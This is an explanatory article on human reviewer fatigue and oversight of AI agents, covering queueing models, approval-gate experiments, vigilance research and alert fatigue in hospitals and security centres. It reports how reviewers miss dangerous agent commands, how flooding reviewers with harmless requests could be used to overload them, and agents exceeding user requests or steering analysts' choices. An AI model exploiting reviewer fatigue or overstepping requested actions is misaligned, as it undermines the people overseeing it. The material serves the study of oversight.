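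The benefit of resting is easiest to see when the state changes slowly compared with the time one item takes. Then *x* is the share of time the reviewer works, and throughput is *x / S(x)*. Suppose an item takes 3 minutes when the reviewer works up to 80% of the time, and the time per item then rises linearly to 6 minutes at 100%.

| Share of time working | Minutes per item | Items per hour |
|---|---|---|
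| 60% | 3 | 12 |
| 80% | 3 | 16 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 12 |
| 100% | 6 | 10 |

A reviewer who rests a fifth of the time finishes 16 items an hour, and one who never rests finishes 10. The size of this gap depends on the numbers chosen here, but whenever the best threshold is below 100%, a reviewer who takes breaks can sustain a higher rate than one who doesn't. If people slow down only slightly when they are busy, the best policy is to work without breaks.

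How well real people fit the model is less clear. In a later paper, *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, Savla and Frazzoli cite an earlier experiment in which service time had a U shape, but they call this only "a loose experimental justification". Patterns in workplace data also vary. Toll collectors have worked faster in heavy traffic than in light, and some hospital staff speed up under load at first, then slow down after prolonged overwork.

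### How a short surge can leave a lasting backlog

In the table above, the reviewer finishes 12 items an hour both at 60% busy and at 90%. If exactly 12 items arrive each hour, the workload can balance at either level, but only the balance at 60% is stable. The 90% level is a tipping point, below which the reviewer drifts back towards 60% and above which the reviewer falls behind. At 85%, for example, each item takes 3.75 minutes, so 12 items fill only 75% of the hour. At 95%, each item takes 5.25 minutes, so 12 items need 63 minutes.

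Suppose *τ* is three hours, the reviewer is at 60%, and 15 extra items arrive all at once. The reviewer works without a break and clears them in just under two hours, before slowing down at all, then returns to the earlier rhythm.

With 40 extra items, the reviewer passes 80% after about two hours and begins to slow. The backlog shrinks to about 15 after five and a half hours, but by then each item takes five minutes and the backlog starts to grow again, even though arrivals have been back at 12 an hour since the surge. At a constant three minutes per item, the reviewer would have cleared all 40 in five hours. A reviewer who follows the threshold rule and takes breaks from 80% onwards clears them in about eight hours.

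A night's rest would end this lock-in. With *τ* at three hours, sixteen hours off bring the state from 100% to below 1%. A lock-in would last for weeks only if overnight rest didn't repair the slowdown, as with exhaustion after long overwork. The backlog could also slow reviews directly, because a code change that has waited for two weeks may no longer fit the current code and then takes longer to review.

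In *Service Systems with Slowdowns*, Dong, Feldman and Yom-Tov (2015) study this second possibility for service systems in general. If service slows only a little under congestion, the system needs somewhat different staffing but otherwise behaves normally. If it slows a lot, the system switches at random between a good-service regime and a poor-service one, which they call bistability. Waiting customers can give up in their model, so the queue doesn't grow forever. They propose limiting admissions to keep the system out of the poor-service regime.

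*The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems* (2015) finds two similar regimes when customers who had to wait take longer to serve. Scheduling can also make things worse. According to *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown* (2025), a scheduling policy for such a system has to balance the fastest immediate reduction in costs against the risk of getting stuck with a long queue. Computer scientists call a related problem metastable failure, and *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple model of it.

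Lock-in and windup both prolong a problem after its cause has ended, but they are otherwise nearly opposite. A wound-up controller has its full strength and applies it for too long, so the remedy is to reduce its stored demand. A locked-in reviewer has lost capacity and gets too little done, and needs rest or fewer arrivals to recover.

Windup and lock-in would also look different in records. With windup, every extra hour at the limit adds to the overshoot. With lock-in, the backlog clears after surges below a certain size but not after larger ones. Stein describes unstable processes that similarly can recover only from some starting points.

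Both problems can occur together. If a manager responds to a persistent backlog by cancelling breaks, the demand for correction grows while output falls from 16 items an hour towards 10. The manager sees this as a reason to demand even more.

Savla and Frazzoli's model covers how fast the operator works but not how accurately. Every item eventually gets a complete review, however tired the operator is, so the model can't represent reviewers who keep the queue short by skimming.

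### Busy reviewers who check less

*Scheduling a Human Channel* (Bastopcu and Ulukus, 2018) uses the same state equation, but the quality of a result increases with the time spent on the task, with diminishing returns. The operator has a fixed number of tasks and a fixed total time. The best schedule is to work without rest until the state reaches a permitted maximum, then alternate between rest and work. Because the model fixes this maximum in advance, it doesn't describe what happens to quality when an operator exceeds it.

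Bartolucci and Vivo do describe how overload lowers quality, and they don't need tiredness to explain it. In their model, a reviewer glances at each draft and estimates the probability that it contains an error. A full check costs time, and the longer the queue, the more that time costs, because each minute delays everything behind it. A reviewer who weighs this delay against the harm of a missed error will check only those drafts whose estimated probability of error exceeds

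*p = θ / (κ · K)*

where *θ* is the cost of reviewer time at the current level of congestion, *κ* is how quickly checking finds errors, and *K* is the cost of an error that escapes. The reviewer passes everything below *p* unread. Above it, the reviewer checks a draft until the remaining probability of an error has fallen to *p*.

In one of their examples, the reviewer checks a given draft less carefully when risky drafts become more common, even though the arrival rate stays the same. Risky drafts need more checking, which lengthens the queue, so each minute spent on one draft delays more of the others. The threshold at which the reviewer stops checking therefore rises from an 11% remaining chance of error to 33%. With their parameters, a draft that starts with a 50% chance of containing an error gets 13 minutes of checking instead of 46.

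Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewers are also far from full capacity in this example, with their load rising only from 50% to 62%. If real reviewers behave like this, their standards will begin to slip long before any measure of capacity shows a problem, so a team that watches for 100% load will notice too late.

A threshold that moves with the queue is the drifting setpoint that would prevent windup. When the queue shortens, reviewer time becomes less scarce and the threshold falls again. The reviewer returns to the old standard without overshooting, but the errors missed in the meantime remain.

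The model assumes a reviewer who calculates well and accounts for the full harm of a missed error. Where that harm is very large, the threshold should stay low even under congestion, so the drift ought to be smallest for the most dangerous items. A reviewer whose manager asks about delays every day but rarely hears about missed errors would let more through than is optimal in the model.

### Asking more often and catching less

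Turan's simulation applies a similar idea to approval gates, but here the reviewer gets worse because of fatigue. It uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them deliberately hard to judge, such as installing an unfamiliar package or running a disguised command. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A program called the guard scores each action's risk from 0 to 100, lets those below a cutoff run and escalates the rest to the reviewer.

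The reviewer's reliability, meaning the probability of catching a harmful action, depends on how many requests they have already handled:

*r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))*

Here, *ℓ* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every harmful action among the first 25 requests, 90% at the 30th, half at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varies the cutoff to find the share of actions that the guard should escalate.

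| Reviewer capacity | Best share to escalate | Harmful actions that get through at the best share | Harmful actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets 57% of the harmful actions through. If the guard escalates only 64% of actions, this falls to 42%. The guard then lets more harmful actions run without review, but the reviewer is less tired and catches a larger share of the harmful actions that are escalated. Once the guard escalates more than the best share, the added fatigue causes more misses than the additional checks prevent.

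The percentages are high partly because the guard is weak. On these difficult cases, it could catch every harmful action only by also stopping nearly every safe one. Using a stronger language model improved its scores only modestly. Turan also defines "harmful" broadly, including all 52 actions that require approval, many of which a careful reviewer might well allow.

Much of the result depends on the order in which requests arrive. In the formula, a harmless request does damage only by tiring the reviewer before later requests. If the reviewer, with a capacity of 25, could read all 83 harmful actions first, about 37% of them would get through even with the guard escalating everything, less than the 42% at Turan's best setting.

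No one can rank requests perfectly by risk. At an approval gate, an agent usually has to wait for an answer before it continues, so the reviewer can't leave its harmless requests until later. But people who audit finished work can start with the riskiest items, so a long list does less harm if the ranking is reasonably good.

Turan openly assumes the fatigue curve, and nobody measured the 2% decline per request or the 20% floor. The finding that more requests can make a system less safe follows from that assumed decline. If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would let the fewest harmful actions through. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, which makes the results too optimistic, and never recovers during the session, which makes them too pessimistic for reviewers who take breaks.

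The labels come from one person, Turan, so they can't establish which actions are harmful. To see how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model label the same actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one compliance-minded. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe. This suggests that a model's instructions affect how it rates risk, but it is poor evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree.

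If real reviewers tire in this way, someone could overload them on purpose, so an organisation should treat a sudden flood of harmless requests as a possible security problem.

### Tiring and limited reviewers in earlier models

Turan credits these mechanisms to two earlier systems from learning to defer, a field in which a program learns when to decide a case itself and when to pass it to a person.

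The first is FALCON, which Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. It counts the cases a person has handled and uses that count, along with the details of the new case, to decide who should handle the new case. The simulated person gets more accurate before tiring. In one curve, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% after a few cases and eventually falls towards 70%.

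Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON with simulated people on four image collections. On the largest, the AI classifier alone is right about 65% of the time, while the simulated people are right between 80% and 100% of the time at their best and between 40% and 50% when exhausted. Because people are more accurate than the AI only while they are fresh, it makes sense to save them for difficult cases. FALCON was more accurate than methods that treat human ability as constant, whatever share of the cases the AI handled. This is a fair test of the method, but the simulated people were designed to tire, so the advantage shows what a scheduler could gain if it knew roughly how reviewers tire.

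The second system, DeCCaF, gives each reviewer a hard limit on cases instead of a fatigue curve. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that a method without such limits could send every case to the best reviewer, which would be unworkable in a real team. DeCCaF estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge each case correctly, then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's limit.

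Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on applications for bank accounts with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. In their main weighting, a missed fraud counted about 18 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer. Across all settings, DeCCaF reduced the weighted total of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives. The workload limit keeps analysts from receiving too many cases. But the simulated analysts are as accurate on their last case as on their first, so the model can't be used to decide where to set the limit.

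The two systems also model rest differently from Savla and Frazzoli's equation. In FALCON, a short break has no effect, and people recover completely between sessions. In the equation, recovery begins as soon as work stops. Whether a tired reviewer needs ten minutes away from the screen or has to stop for the day depends on which assumption is closer to the truth. For agent oversight, Turan proposes a study to fit the reliability curve to human reviewers.

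## What experiments show about people approving agents' actions

Real people answering permission prompts may miss most harmful actions from the start, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer catches all of them while fresh. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in a test environment and approved or refused an agent's commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

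Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated classifier that decides on each action in the user's place, and it blocked 937 (89%). The published figures are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
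| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that used both checks and stopped every command either one rejected would catch 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

The gain is small even for reviewers this weak. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's decisions, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6, and the combined rate would have been 90.5%. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too. A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, which these reviewers rarely did.

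### How much of the failure is due to load

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed about the same.

Reviewers catch about 70% fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, but this decline accounts for few of the misses. Out of 100 dangerous commands shown late in a session, about 95 get through, and 83 of those would have got through early on as well, so load can explain at most the other 12. Even if every tester had been fresh, and had done as well on the classifier's misses as on everything else, the testers and the classifier together would have caught only about 91% of dangerous commands.

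The trial therefore supports one part of Turan's assumed fatigue curve and contradicts another. The testers' relative decline was not far from the 80% Turan assumed, but they started below 20%, the level the simulated reviewer reaches only when exhausted.

Something other than load must explain the early misses, possibly the prompt itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show commands rather than their effects on the user's files. It gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine even though the script can contain any code. Anthropic calls its test commands "clearly dangerous", but the danger may have been clearer to the people who chose them than to a tester who saw one for a few seconds. The testers also had little reason to care what happened to a test environment.

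Even the fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to load. Anthropic doesn't say whether the swap came at a random moment. If it depended on time, testers who clicked through prompts quickly would have answered more of them before the swap, and they might have missed the command whenever it appeared. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers were in the early and late groups. The overall rate of 13.6% is much closer to 17% than to 5%, so the late group was probably smaller and its figure less certain.

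### A company's test of its own product

Anthropic published the trial in its announcement that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the result. A gap of 800 commands to 6 is far too large to be due to chance, but the choice of commands, testers and setting could have favoured the classifier.

The setting probably made people look like worse reviewers than they are, because a test environment feels safe. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners monitored agents more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how tired or short of time they were. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and real stakes don't guarantee attention. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported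 approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of seven types of action.

The trial also tested only obvious dangers. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of the same classifier on deliberately ambiguous cases, found that the classifier missed significantly more than Anthropic had reported. People may do better or worse than 13.6% on such cases, where the right answer can depend on what the user wanted.

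The result also doesn't include how often testers refused harmless commands, so someone who refused 14% of all prompts at random would have gotten the same score.

Willison (2026), a software developer commenting independently, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resisting hidden malicious instructions.

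### Attention falls with time

Psychologists have studied a similar decline since the 1940s. In Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one per second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened 12 times in each half-hour of a two-hour session. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth.

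Many later experiments have found this vigilance decrement, but its cause is disputed. People may become less able to tell a signal from a non-signal, become less ready to report one, or briefly stop paying attention. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found evidence for all three in the same task.

Mackworth's watchers lost about 15% of their detections over two hours. The same proportional loss would have taken Anthropic's testers from 17% to about 14.5%, but they fell to 5%. The tasks are very different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that time on the job doesn't fully explain the testers' decline.

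It also matters whether the testers became less able to recognise danger or just less ready to refuse. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell harmful from harmless items as

*d′ = z(share of harmful items refused) − z(share of harmless items refused)*

where *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations. Suppose fresh testers refuse 17% of dangerous commands and 3% of ordinary ones, which is the overall rejection rate for permission prompts among Claude Code's users. Then *d′* is about 0.9. If testers later refuse 5% of dangerous commands and still 3% of ordinary ones, *d′* falls to about 0.2 and they can barely tell the two apart. But if they now refuse only 0.5% of ordinary commands, *d′* is still 0.9. They would be as discerning as before and would simply have become reluctant to say no. Rest might help in the first case. In the second, it would probably help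 more to change what reviewers expect to see, or what a refusal costs them.

### Rare targets are easier to miss

People also miss more when there is little to find, because they learn to stop looking sooner. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

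Fleck and Mitroff (2007) disputed this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They argued that people had often seen the target but pressed the "nothing here" key out of habit. When people could correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Later work from Wolfe's group found that people still often miss some types of rare target even when they can correct themselves. Both findings apply to approval gates. Some wrong approvals may be slips that the user notices a second later, but by then the command may already have run.

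In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss rare targets mainly because they become less ready to report a target, not less able to see one. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback worked. People then kept their better standard for a while in a run with few targets.

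Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped a set of mammograms into radiologists' routine screening work, where cancer is rare, and also had radiologists read the same set in a session where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during routine work and 12% in the other session.

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial could reflect tiredness, a learned expectation that prompts will be harmless, or both. A tester who has answered 50 harmless prompts has done more work than one who has answered five, and has also seen more evidence that dangerous ones don't come up. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the number of prompts and the share of dangerous ones independently.

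### Trust in a system that is usually right

An agent whose last 50 commands were fine looks reliable. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task that required them to respond to events shown on their gauges. Some also had an automated aid that pointed the events out. When the aid failed to mention an event that the gauges showed, people with the aid missed it 41% of the time, while people without the aid missed only 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, people followed it 65% of the time.

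Excessive trust depends partly on load. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people did two other tasks while monitoring an automated system that sometimes failed. They caught about 33% of its failures when its reliability was constant and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, the problem disappeared. This kind of load comes from other tasks competing for the reviewer's attention at the same moment, not from a long queue. A developer who answers approval prompts while writing something else faces a similar load.

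Moray and Inagaki (2000) object that a missed failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent. If a system almost never fails, a sensible reviewer checks it only occasionally and will miss some failures by bad luck. To show that people trust a machine too much, an experiment has to compare how often they check it with how often they should. Anthropic's trial doesn't make this comparison, but it's hard to argue that checking one prompt in seven is optimal when the prompts may contain clearly dangerous commands.

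In more recent experiments with agents, people with light workloads also trusted faulty work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each did six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks and a comment explained the fault, and in the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants were warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

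Neither a long queue nor extremely rare defects can explain these misses, since two-thirds of the tasks contained some kind of defect. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, while beginners fixed 17%. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though they probably spent some of the extra time on the repair itself.

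The participants also improved during the session. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their first three solutions. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the improvement also fits Wolfe and colleagues' finding that feedback can restore a reviewer's standard.

A visible failure seemed to help participants fix hidden defects only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The exact rates mean little with so few cases, and overall participants did no better after a visible failure than before it. Still, they seem to have relaxed after a single good result, which is the opposite of what windup would produce.

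Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each of 12 people working with a web-browsing agent. In the first, ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium's annual passes ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Some justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process.

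Experts defer to agents as well, even with very few decisions to make. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 analysts each worked through a data set with a coding agent. The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible methods. For each choice, a coin flip decided which method the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

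This result shows how much an agent can decide even when no one is overloaded. It doesn't measure error, because both options were acceptable and good arguments may have persuaded some analysts. The trial comes partly from Anthropic, and according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

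### What fewer prompts would cure

The vigilance decrement depends on how long people have been working, so shorter sessions or fewer prompts should reduce it. The rare-target effect depends on the share of harmful items, which doesn't necessarily change when there are fewer prompts. Trust grows with the agent's record of success. Fewer prompts don't change that record, though they may leave the reviewer with fewer competing demands.

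Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The last column below applies the miss rates from Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's experiment, using 30% when about one item in a hundred is harmful and 16% when one in ten is.

| Change | Prompts people see | Harmful ones among them | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 | 3 |
| Half of all actions run unreviewed, chosen at random | 500 | 5 | 6.5 |
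| A filter lets 900 harmless actions run | 100 | 10 | 1.6 |
| The filter also blocks 9 of the harmful ones itself | 91 | 1 | 0.3 |

Dropping prompts at random leaves harmful actions as rare as before among the prompts people see, and lets five of them run with no review. A filter that removes only harmless actions gives people less to read and makes them more likely to find something when they look. If the filter also blocks most of the harmful actions, the fewest get through overall, but they are again rare among the prompts people see, which is when reviewers miss the most. These figures come from an experiment in which people searched for tools in pictures, and the testers in Anthropic's trial missed far more, so only the direction of the differences applies to approving agents' actions.

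One experiment reduced the number of prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to decide on all 18 blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions. In a second group, a model let 8 harmless actions run, and people decided on the other 10, which included all 7 excessive ones. That group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions.

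Fewer prompts and a higher share of bad ones should both have helped, but there was no improvement, even though people in the second group spent longer on each prompt. They took about 12 seconds, compared with 8. However, 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes is probably too few to tire anyone, and excessive actions, at 7 in 18, were never rare. The study therefore doesn't rule out a benefit at the volumes developers face.

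A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing for each of four kinds of action whether the assistant could always proceed, had to ask or could never do it. They mostly chose "ask" and then saw about 11 prompts on average. This group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who decided on everything, mainly because they approved more of the ones they were asked about. (Yan assigned some of this group's participants after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised.)

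Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, but the two studies measured different things. An action that exceeds a request isn't always unwelcome. Among participants who decided on every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling. They read plain-language descriptions of both actions, including any recipient or amount. That may be another reason they refused more often than the testers who had to judge a command.

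## What hospitals and security teams have learned about alert fatigue

Doctors and security analysts were responding to many software warnings years before developers began approving agents' commands. Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to warnings because the warnings are many, repeated or mostly false.

When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's software checks it against the patient's record. A warning interrupts the order if the drug could interact with another the patient is taking, or if the patient has a recorded allergy to it. The doctor can change the order or override the warning, often by choosing a reason from a list. Other alerts usually appear when a doctor opens the patient's record, and remind the doctor of recommended care, such as a vaccination that is due.

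A security analyst works in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks. Detection tools raise an alert when activity matches a rule. A central system combines the alerts with logs and other data and passes alarms to an analyst, who decides whether each one is a real attack. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. The largest organisations in the survey received more than 100,000 alerts a day and had fewer than 20 analysts. If each analyst worked eight hours and they tried to read every alert, they would have less than six seconds for each one.

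Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts in the 23 hospital studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020). At one large security site, about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks, according to a measurement cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026).

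### Why a high override rate says little by itself

Doctors may override an alert because it's wrong for the patient or because they didn't read it. In one outpatient study in Poly and colleagues' review, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Experts who checked the records agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides but only 12% of the kidney ones. So despite nearly identical override rates, doctors wrongly dismissed about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and 69 of every 100 kidney alerts.

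These expert judgments are uncertain. For drug interactions, the share of overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 0% in one study to more than 80% in others. Hospitals use different alerts, but the studies also used different criteria for judging whether an override was appropriate.

When alerts are rarely useful, even people who read them carefully will override most of them. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers examined 382 alerts for drugs with high override rates and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor who judged every one of these alerts correctly would still override 93% of them, which is close to the 100% expected from a doctor who read none.

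In Alahmadi and colleagues' study, one analyst estimated that 99% of alarms are false. Most of the false alarms were what another analyst called benign triggers, where the rule worked as designed but the activity was legitimate. For example, one company sold furniture called a "drop table". That is also the name of a database command for deleting data, so every sale set off the alarm for a database attack. The security team couldn't turn the rule off, because a real attack would look similar.

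Alahmadi and colleagues recount that in 2013, a new detection tool at the retailer Target spotted malware that attackers were using to steal customers' card data. The security team in Bangalore passed the tool's alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that function.

Asking people for their reasons may not separate good dismissals from bad ones. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees were right about 83% of the time but could rarely give a correct justification. A poor explanation is weak evidence that someone didn't look at an alert. A menu choice such as "will monitor", one of the most common reasons doctors give for dismissing alerts,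 is probably even weaker evidence of whether they looked.

### More reminders, fewer accepted

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, in which people have too much information and too little time to find what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The study used three and a half years of records from 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York, including about 1.27 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts.

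The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference to acceptance.

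If an additional reminder causes the 30% drop, adding reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. The table starts from a clinician who sees 3.2 reminders per visit and accepts 19.4% of them (both medians), and applies the 30% change in both directions.

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 27.7% | 61 |
| 3.2 | 19.4% | 62 |
| 4.2 | 13.6% | 57 |
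| 5.2 | 9.5% | 49 |

This resembles Turan's simulated result that asking more often can catch less, but here the rate of decline is estimated from real decisions. The finding isn't firmly established, because Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians rather than following the same ones as their number of reminders changed. Clinicians who see more reminders may differ in other ways, although the analysis adjusted for how ill their patients were. The size of the drop is also uncertain. If it were 18%, the low end of the confidence interval, a fourth reminder would slightly increase the total accepted.

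The study found little sign of desensitisation. Of six reminders introduced during the period, only the one for flu vaccination had acceptance that peaked early and then fell, and more patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by later in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation in general, and an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite did find it. In that trial, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

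Clinicians seem to override repeated reminders more because they have already made up their minds than because they are tired. They overrode 88% of a reminder's later appearances for the same patient if they had overridden it the first time, and 52% if they had accepted it. Repeating the first decision may be reasonable when nothing about the patient has changed, but it also means that a mistaken first dismissal is likely to persist.

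### The shape of the decline

Turan's simulated reviewer catches everything up to a threshold number of requests and then gets worse. The clinic data show no sign of a threshold, since acceptance was already falling among clinicians who saw about three reminders per visit, but Ancker and colleagues' analyses can't rule one out. Their statistical model assumes the same percentage drop for every additional reminder, so it would not show a threshold. Their simpler comparison only splits clinicians at the median number of reminders. Those above it accepted 16% of reminders, and those below it accepted 27%.

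Other evidence also doesn't show whether attention falls gradually or suddenly as alerts increase. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a British study in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant than those with fewer than 10, and overrode more alerts. Comparing two groups can't separate a gradual decline from a sudden one, and the nurses rated their own vigilance. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue in terms of thresholds, such as a maximum share of alerts left uninvestigated. These thresholds are targets that each site chooses for itself, and nobody has observed attention collapsing at them.

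Some studies find no relation between alert volume and how clinicians respond. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review in which hospitals with more alerts did not have higher override rates. One possible reason is that acceptance rates had already fallen as low as they could. In Ancker and colleagues' own data, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, which left little room for a further drop.

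Baseman and colleagues ran a trial that sent health workers public health messages by email, fax or text message. For each additional message per week, the odds of remembering a message's content were 41% lower. This finding concerns memory, not decisions about patients. The trial also randomised how the messages arrived but not how many each person received, so people who received more may also have been busier or more sceptical.

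### What happens when hospitals remove alerts

If overload makes people miss alerts, they should respond better to the remaining alerts once others are removed. Override rates alone can't show whether they do. In one study that Ancker and colleagues cite, a hospital retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts, and its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Suppose the pharmacists had been overriding 930 of every 1,000 alerts. If the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%. The rate could therefore fall this much without anyone paying more attention.

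*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) tracked prescriptions before and after a hospital removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 alerts a month. Prescribing did not change significantly, which suggests that the removed alerts had little effect and were worth removing. Their removal saved doctors thousands of interruptions, but the study doesn't show that doctors read the remaining alerts more carefully. In the accompanying survey, 55% of physicians admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them.

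These before-and-after comparisons can't show whether attention returns within a day or over months. Researchers would have to track responses to the same useful alerts week by week after others are removed. The speed of recovery probably depends on why attention declined. A tired doctor might recover overnight, but one who has learned that alerts are usually irrelevant may need to see a run of good ones first. Learning seems the more likely cause in Ancker and colleagues' study, where repeated alerts made a difference but yearly workload didn't, though yearly totals are a poor measure of how tired someone was on a given afternoon.

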